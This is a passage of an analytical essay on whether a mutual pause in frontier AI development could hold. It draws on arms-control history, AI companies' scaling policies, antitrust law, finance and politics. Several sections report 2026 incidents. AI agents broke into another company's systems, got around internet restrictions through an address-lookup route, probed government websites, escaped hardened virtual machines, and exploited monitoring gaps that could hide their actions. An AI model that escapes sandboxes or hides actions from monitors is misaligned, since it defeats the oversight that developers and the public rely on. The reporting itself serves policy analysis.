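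Officials disagreed with Trump about the motive. In a briefing that Defense Daily reported, they insisted that the withdrawal "really doesn't have anything to do with China", and one said the treaty could survive if Russia destroyed the missile. Neither reason was new. The United States had publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty since 2014 without leaving it, and as recently as December 2017 the Trump administration had set out a strategy for bringing Russia back into compliance. The violation gave the United States a legal reason to leave, while China's missiles reduced the value of staying, which Russian compliance would not have changed.

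After the withdrawal, the U.S. Department of Defense said it would fully pursue conventional ground-launched missiles. Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region where the United States had not deployed them, according to Exchange Monitor. But Washington said Russia had already fielded the 9M729 missile, so accepting the offer would have meant overlooking the original violation. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich says the pledge slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat but was "already history" by March 2026.

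### The test moratoria that have lasted

In October 1991 Gorbachev again stopped Soviet nuclear tests. This time the United States followed, with a bipartisan halt passed by Congress that became law a year after Gorbachev's move. China stopped testing in 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The major powers' restraint has therefore rested mainly on national promises for about three decades.

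Gorbachev's two offers were much the same, but by 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals, relations were good, and each government wanted to cut military spending. Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided restraint works better once weapons development has levelled off. That is discouraging for AI, because companies usually start on the next model as soon as they finish one.

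The United States has another reason to keep its moratorium. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to resume testing if America does, which would let them catch up in nuclear knowledge. American laboratories can also use computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, instead of full tests. These arguments explain American restraint better than Chinese restraint, since a country with less test experience has more to learn from new explosions. If China resumed testing, however, it would lose the restraint of a more experienced rival.

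#### The strain since October 2025

In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what he meant.

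The administration became more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the UN Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing larger ones. According to Fox News' *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test*, he also accused China of "decoupling", the method of hiding a test in a cavern that had worried Eisenhower's advisers in 1959. TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* reports that his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis, but ruled out huge atmospheric explosions and gave no date. China called the accusation "outright lies". Washington has also accused Russia of small secret tests, which Russia denies.

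The evidence that China carried out a nuclear test is thin but hard to dismiss. Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded in Kazakhstan and said there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. The Slovak newspaper Pravda's *Rusko varuje USA pred obnovením jadrových testov* gives the estimated size as about ten tons of TNT. The organisation that monitors the test ban found two small seismic events 12 seconds apart but could not determine their cause. Dnes.bg's *Наистина ли Китай тества ядрени оръжия?* says the organisation's system is designed to detect nuclear explosions above about 500 tons, roughly fifty times the estimated size of the alleged test. China could therefore have carried out a test that the organisation was unable to confirm, but the signals are too weak to prove it.

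Under the phrase "equal basis", whether the United States refrains from nuclear testing depends on what its government believes about other countries' explosions, which may be too small to verify. Russia warned that an American test would set off a "domino effect", according to TRT World's *Fresh US nuclear tests may unleash dangerous 'domino effect'*.

Bidgood and Revill still counted the American moratorium on nuclear testing as unbroken in 2026. On 1 October that year, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests. This work could narrow the dispute without breaking the moratorium, but better detection could also strengthen the case against China.

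### What separates the four cases

| | Could rivals detect a breach? | What could a breach gain? | Third parties | Support at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1985–1987 | Yes, except for very small tests | Better weapons, but not dominance | Britain, France and China kept testing | Signs of Soviet pressure to resume |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Barely, until a defector came forward | Surprise in a major war | Soviet scientists named China as a target | Soviet generals and leading scientists wanted the weapons |
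| INF Treaty | Yes, but proof took years | A banned class of missile | China could build freely | A US president could leave without Congress |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, except for very small tests | Little for the most experienced power | China joined in 1996 | Congress backed the US halt, and laboratories had substitutes |

How easily a violation or a rival's activity could be detected affected how each restraint came under strain, but did not decide whether the restraint survived. The Soviet halt on nuclear testing ended even though everyone could see the American tests of 1985–1987. The germ weapons treaty survived an enormous secret breach, partly because the other side did not know about the breach for years.

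A country outside an arms restraint affects it most when a member fears that country. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested them six times between 2006 and 2017, but the major powers did not resume their own tests. China's missiles had more effect on the INF Treaty because the United States saw China as a direct rival. A hold between American and Chinese AI developers might likewise survive competition from a weak outsider but not from a strong one.

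None of these breaches could have made the violator safe from retaliation. Governments could argue for years about a Russian missile, or learn of a germ programme more than a decade late, and still have time to respond. They would not have that time if a breach gave the violator a decisive advantage.

These cases cannot show how often restraint fails, because they were chosen for whether and how they ended. Estimating a failure rate would require a full list of comparable restraints, including obscure ones that never caused a crisis. Comparing the cases also gives only weak evidence about why restraints end or last, because there are only four and they differ in many ways.

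## Why do AI companies drop or cut short their own pauses?

An AI company that made its promise alone can replace it by publishing a new one, while a state that wants to escape an arms treaty has to withdraw openly or cheat. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause this way in February 2026. OpenAI did stop parts of its training in 2026, but restarted most of that work within weeks.

### A pledge with an exception for rivals

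Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before reaching a level, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

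From the start, Anthropic reserved the right, in a footnote to the pledge, to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. A competitor that was just less careful than Anthropic would not have qualified.

The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. An ordinary commercial rival could meet this condition, so the pledge was already conditional 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund report that many people still thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic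 did not correct them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the pledge. Anthropic still promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep its existing protections against theft of its models and against their use in making chemical or biological weapons. But it now lists stronger measures, such as security that can stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry, so it can fall short of them without breaking a promise. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its remaining unilateral promises.

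### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do the work of a large team of top researchers or dramatically speed it up.

In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead."

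In the second case, strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

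Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one rival is careless. Suppose three other companies are about to build highly capable models. Even if two of them can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic is released from its promise if the third is careless.

The new version also favours carrying on, rather than pausing, when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under the second version, Anthropic had to point to a careless rival before it could relax its safeguards. Now it has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack that information.

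Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The appendix in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same commitments, plus a statement added in April that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This wording leaves the decision entirely to the company. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

The July revision changed the automated AI research test, which is meant to identify highly capable models. A model now passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold combined gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

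Suppose instead that compute grew only 1.5 times, while AI systems doing research made algorithms six times as efficient. The combined gain would still be nine times, so the pace would not have doubled. Anthropic confirms that it would not count such a case, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its reason is that a steady pace may continue. But the company could depend heavily on AI systems for research without having to consider whether its promises to delay applied, unless those systems could replace its whole research staff.

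### Would pausing alone make AI less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was not responding to a rival's actions. Eisenhower likewise freed the United States from the nuclear test moratorium in December 1959, before he had decided to resume testing.

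Whether the argument works depends on how likely a rival is to overtake and how much more dangerous its AI would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's next model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that a pause would cut this to 5%, and that a careless rival's model would carry a 30% risk. If only the first company to finish matters, pausing alone raises the total risk when the chance of being overtaken is above 20%. If the rival's model carried only a 12% risk, that chance would have to exceed 71%.

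By this reasoning, a company with a long lead should pause, which is consistent with the first promise in the appendix. But the calculation also depends on how careful the company thinks it is. If every developer believes it is much more careful than the others, each can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going.

The second reason is that the old policy discouraged honesty. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund also write that the exception for rivals could distort judgement, because Anthropic would have been tempted to use it by arguing that its own model added little to the danger, even if it added a lot.

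Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead publishes a report every three to six months on its risks and its reasons for continuing. It could admit that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still release its model. That gives the company less reason to play down the danger, but it also means that admitting the danger has fewer consequences.

### What critics say about dropping the pledge

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have persuaded others to act. A report with the same conclusion would probably get much less attention.

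This is a good reply to Anthropic's main argument, which assumes a pause wouldn't change what rivals do. If a pause led governments to restrain every company, the one that paused would lose much less. But nobody knows how likely governments are to do that. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

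They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without matching Anthropic's new reports. Those reports rely mainly on what Anthropic says about itself, because the policy requires outside review only in limited cases.

They nevertheless came to view the policy more favourably overall as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place. But this defence implies that the pledge was a weak restraint, since they did not expect it to survive competition.

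### How other companies treat their rivals' conduct

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

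Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also in a 2025 version, is less specific. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless most developers adopt them. Google DeepMind could therefore decline to adopt these safeguards because other developers have not adopted similar ones, whereas OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released something dangerous.

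Conditional promises of this kind can support a mutual hold if each company can see that the others are keeping to it. They can also fail in sequence, because one company's weaker safeguards give a second company grounds to relax its own, and that decision may then affect a third. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

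In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

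OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

These pauses were expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored. The pauses also interrupted safety work, because researchers need to run models to study them, which is hard to do during a hold if the experiments are a security risk. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

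OpenAI has presented the summer pause as an example of acting on its promise to slow or stop when it cannot adequately safeguard a system. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. The company plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's clause on rivals may change.

Anthropic, too, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer.

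### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause began after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. The company had blocked ordinary web connections, but the system that looks up internet addresses could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

Reports give different dates for this. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

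OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In its incident report, however, OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its internet restrictions. The wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

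OpenAI had difficulty stopping even one run. In August, it had told staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, the automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether they should have ended the run. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reports. OpenAI decided never to resume training that model.

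### Did competition end the pauses?

OpenAI gave security reasons for ending each pause:

| What OpenAI paused | When it resumed | What it did first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | After two weeks | Strengthened research environments and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
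| Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 1 October | Fixed the internet gap and tested for other ways out |

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and, according to The Tribune, said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

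None of these accounts contains evidence that pressure from a rival ended a pause early, but OpenAI would have had little reason to publish such evidence. It also decided for itself when its systems were safe enough, with limited outside checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

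The pauses were also a mild test of whether a company can resist competition. Two weeks is short compared with the lead that the best closed models have over the best open ones, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly four months. Other work continued during the summer pause, and in each case OpenAI had a security problem that its engineers could fix. A hold for alignment research might last for years without anyone knowing when the problem would be solved.

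OpenAI published its account of the October restart 22 days after it happened. If a rival had made its own pause conditional on OpenAI's and learned of the restart only from that account, it could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause together

Condon reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. A joint pause would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. It could also ease security concerns, since Anthropic notes in its industry recommendations that companies under the same credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as potential model thieves. But a joint pause could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has an incentive to restart early, and an enforceable contract to prevent that might be illegal.

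In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever its supposed benefits. An agreement to delay better AI models could look very similar, since customers would get weaker products and the companies would spend less on competing.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an American engineering society defended its rule against bidding on price by arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

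In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement left the public with dirtier air, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect people. But the case shows that companies can break European competition law by jointly holding back a technology, even if they don't fix prices.

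Companies have more legal freedom to act separately than together. Each can pause on its own, publish its conditions for doing so, or ask the government to restrain everyone. They can also cooperate on safety research and technical standards, though courts may examine the effect on competition. Anthropic adopted its appendix on competitors alone, which is legally safer than a contract. But if several companies held private talks to coordinate such policies, a court could still find that they had made an agreement.

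A government can remove the antitrust obstacle by ordering a pause or by exempting an agreement it supervises. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust claims. Under a similar arrangement for AI, officials would have to define the pause and check compliance, so it would look more like regulation than a private promise.

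Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, with similar standards across countries. American permission for a joint pause would not bind companies in China. If a Chinese company were close to building a highly capable model without strong safeguards, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would not apply, even if the American companies met every condition of their agreement.

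## Who at home presses for development to resume?

A company that agrees to a hold still has to pay for the data centres it ordered when it expected to keep growing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expected to invest $720–740 billion over the full year, mostly in chips and data centres. That equals a little over 2% of annual US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad.

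### Bills that keep arriving

These companies used to cover their investment easily from the cash their businesses earned. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that they had $144 billion left over in the first nine months of 2025, but only $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026. They are also borrowing more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. They will owe interest on that debt even if a hold delays the revenue they expected to pay it with.

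Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its published figures give an idea of how a hold would affect an AI developer. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the same pace. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its compute spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Most of its customers pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic therefore warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

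Even so, a hold of a year or two would probably not bankrupt Anthropic. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. With no revenue and no other costs, it could pay $70 billion a year for three years. It can also leave some contracts early. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for chips into 2029, but Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* notes that it can back out from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

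If Anthropic cancelled contracts, its suppliers would take the loss. Amazon and Google sell it compute, resell its models, and each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the International Monetary Fund's fear that, if AI earned less than expected, such ties could lower share prices, make debts harder to repay, and leave promised revenue unpaid, all at once. Moody's estimates that the five largest data-centre operators have $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). These operators would have good reason to lobby against a hold that made their customers cut back.

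### What shareholders and staff would lose

At its opening price, Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion, or 29 times its annual revenue. Most of that value depends on expected growth. If a hold delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by two years, their present value would fall by 17%, or about $350 billion, at a discount rate of 10% a year. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic earned good profits from its existing models in the meantime, and larger if fixed costs used up its cash or investors doubted that the hold would ever end.

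Share prices can fall this far without a hold. The biggest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, as investors worried about the cost of AI, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some shareholders might welcome a hold if it let companies spend less.

Public shareholders also cannot vote to make Anthropic resume, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' control makes this promise more credible. But they may have to keep their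 shares for up to a year, so they too would lose money if a hold lowered the share price.

Other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and may have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. That gives them a reason to dislike a hold, but AI company staff don't always put the share price first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a group that campaigns against strict AI regulation after many employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

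A hold at a high level of capability would also conflict with what Anthropic told its investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A hold just before recursive self-improvement would stop the work investors had paid for.

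### Holding alone or with rivals

A hold would leave companies with their existing models and the revenue from them. Semafor argues that current AI could support years of innovation and economic growth, given more data centres.

One figure from Anthropic seems to contradict this. More than 80% of its recent revenue came from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). But customers switch to a new model because it is better than the old one. If nobody released anything better, they could keep paying for the same model as it aged.

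If only one company stopped, its customers could go to a rival. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage, so customers could leave quickly without cancelling a subscription. If they moved 5% of their remaining use elsewhere each month (a hypothetical rate), annual revenue of $68 billion would fall to $37 billion within a year.

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when a company falls slightly behind. Mowshowitz says that people disliked several of its models and that OpenAI's new one, Astra, was impressive. Large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were also pushing their staff to use in-house tools. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, but its revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than in the previous quarter. A few poor months slowed Anthropic's growth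 without reducing its sales, though a company that held alone for years would fall much further behind.

OpenAI gained customers despite its summer and September pauses. Daily use of its coding tool, Codex, rose tenfold between early August and October. This suggests that a short pause does not necessarily drive customers away, although the launch of Astra probably contributed to the growth.

Even if a hold bound every American developer, they would still face foreign competition. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Customers still pay more for quality. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. But open models are only about four months behind, so American companies could lose their lead in quality within the first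 year of a hold if Chinese developers continued.

Anthropic's position reflects this difference between holding alone and holding with the rest of the industry. Its prospectus told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

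### The pressure in Washington

President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added, "we have to watch it." In September, he and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it could not force a company to observe a hold.

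The Trump administration's talks with China do not aim at a hold either. The two countries agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and President Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

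The economy gives any president another reason to avoid a hold. Stopping data centre construction would remove a large source of investment, but a hold on capability research would let construction continue, because companies could use the new data centres to serve customers. A freeze on chip production would therefore meet more resistance at home than a limit on research, even though the freeze would do more to preserve the response window.

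There is less evidence about what defence agencies would do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. American officials could use that as an argument for resuming. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use rather than the pace of development.

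Industry money is easier to trace. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the November 2026 congressional elections. Its supporters include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these results are weak evidence of which group persuaded more voters.

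Blocking a law is easier than passing one, as Leading the Future's spokesman hinted when he said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A president can also veto a bill. These obstacles make a hold hard to enact, but they would protect it once enacted, because opponents would need a new law to repeal it. A hold that rested on a president's orders would lack that protection.

### The pressure to slow down

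In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. Other company heads and more than 1,300 computer scientists also backed steps towards a slowdown that month. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

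Voters are worried too. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, and some promised to investigate AI companies. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where her party most needed it to, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

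This is weaker support for a hold than it may look. Many campaigns were about data centres, jobs and the influence of rich donors. A hold on capability research would still let companies build data centres and sell AI that does people's work. A voter could oppose a local data centre without having a view on how capable the next model should be. Ansari's proposal would stop capability research directly, but a law based on it would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

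### What China's leaders would weigh

China's leaders have their own reasons to resist a hold, even though they do not depend on campaign donors or contested elections. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to staying in power, developing the economy and maintaining a modern military, and that it sees AI as a way to manage social stability. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer their own less capable AI to better AI from an international project that exposed their research and weakened the Party's control. Friedman is a commentator and quotes no Chinese official, so this is an interpretation of Chinese policy rather than evidence of what leaders have decided.

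If he is right, Beijing would care more about the terms of a hold than about the pause itself. A hold that gave Chinese companies time to catch up would help the country become self-reliant, but foreign inspections of data centres linked to the military would threaten the Party's control. Friedman points out that Washington is least likely to accept the terms China would like best, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up.

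China could also still gain much from existing AI during a pause. The 2017 national plan set goals for industry as well as research, and companies could pursue the industrial goals by using current models in factories and offices. Ministries that wanted growth would then have less reason to press for a restart than a military that wanted better systems.

The Party's power makes it easier for China both to start a hold and to break it. The state can direct companies and decide who gets land, electricity and finance, so it could order a stop more easily than an American president, who would have to deal with private owners, Congress and the courts. But Friedman thinks China is poorly suited to independent auditing and to outside limits on the Party. If Party leaders decided to resume development, Chinese courts and the legislature would probably not stop them.

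### Does the pressure grow while a hold lasts?

The benefits a country gives up under a hold would add up over time. If better AI would have added one percentage point to economic growth each year, output would be about 1% lower than it could have been after one year of a hold, and about 3% lower after three. The total loss over those three years would be about 6% of a year's output. Opponents could point to medicines and products that did not arrive, but supporters could not show that the hold had prevented a catastrophe. In July 1961, nearly three years into the nuclear test moratorium, Americans who wanted to resume testing outnumbered those who opposed it by more than two to one.

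Investors could adjust faster than voters. Share prices would fall when a hold was announced, and later buyers would pay a price that already reflected the delay. Companies would renegotiate contracts and order fewer chips. The financial losses would therefore be worst at the start.

But a lower share price would also give a company a reason to break the hold, because the price could recover if it restarted. In the earlier example, restarting on the first day of a two-year hold would avoid the whole 17% loss in value. Restarting after a year would avoid a loss of only about 9%, because growth was due to resume a year later anyway. In an open-ended hold, the gain from restarting would not shrink over time. A fixed end date would therefore reduce the pressure from investors, although it can weaken the threat of retaliation.

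Friedman reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate that the Plan A agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 28% over the plan's five-year pause. If political pressure grew over time, more of the risk would come in the later years.

Voters' support for a hold would depend heavily on the harms from AI they could still see. Their concern grew in 2026 during a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a hold would not stop criminals from using existing models. Further attacks might keep voters in favour of restraint, or persuade them that the hold was not working. If the hold began in 2027, a presidential election would follow the next year. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, expects AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. If the hold rested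 on presidential orders and a candidate who opposed it still won, the new president could end it without asking Congress.

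## Can sharing the benefits remove the reason to break a hold?

Much of the pressure to resume development comes from people who expect to lose by waiting. Benefit-sharing aims to assure every party of a share of what advanced AI yields, whoever builds it first, which would ease that pressure. Parties can also make side payments, in which one gives another something of value, such as money, chips or access to a model, for joining or keeping the agreement.

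### What a payment is for

A payment for joining can bring in a country that would otherwise refuse. But the country keeps the money even if it later breaks the hold, so the payment gives it no reason to stay.

A payment for compliance comes in instalments and stops after a breach, so it raises the value of a mutual hold (C) for the country that receives it. If the other party is paying, C falls by the same amount for the payer. In a prisoner's dilemma between equals, both are tempted to break out, and a payment from one to the other increases the payer's temptation as much as it reduces the recipient's.

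Such payments help more when one side gains less from the hold than the other. Gan considers a leader that could expect 55% of control in a race. By his formulas, a mutual hold is then worth 2.68 to the leader and 2.32 to the follower before monitoring costs, and it fails after month 10.8 because the follower is too tempted to break it. If the leader paid the follower 0.18 on condition that both kept the hold, each would get 2.5, and by the same formulas the hold could last until about month 18.

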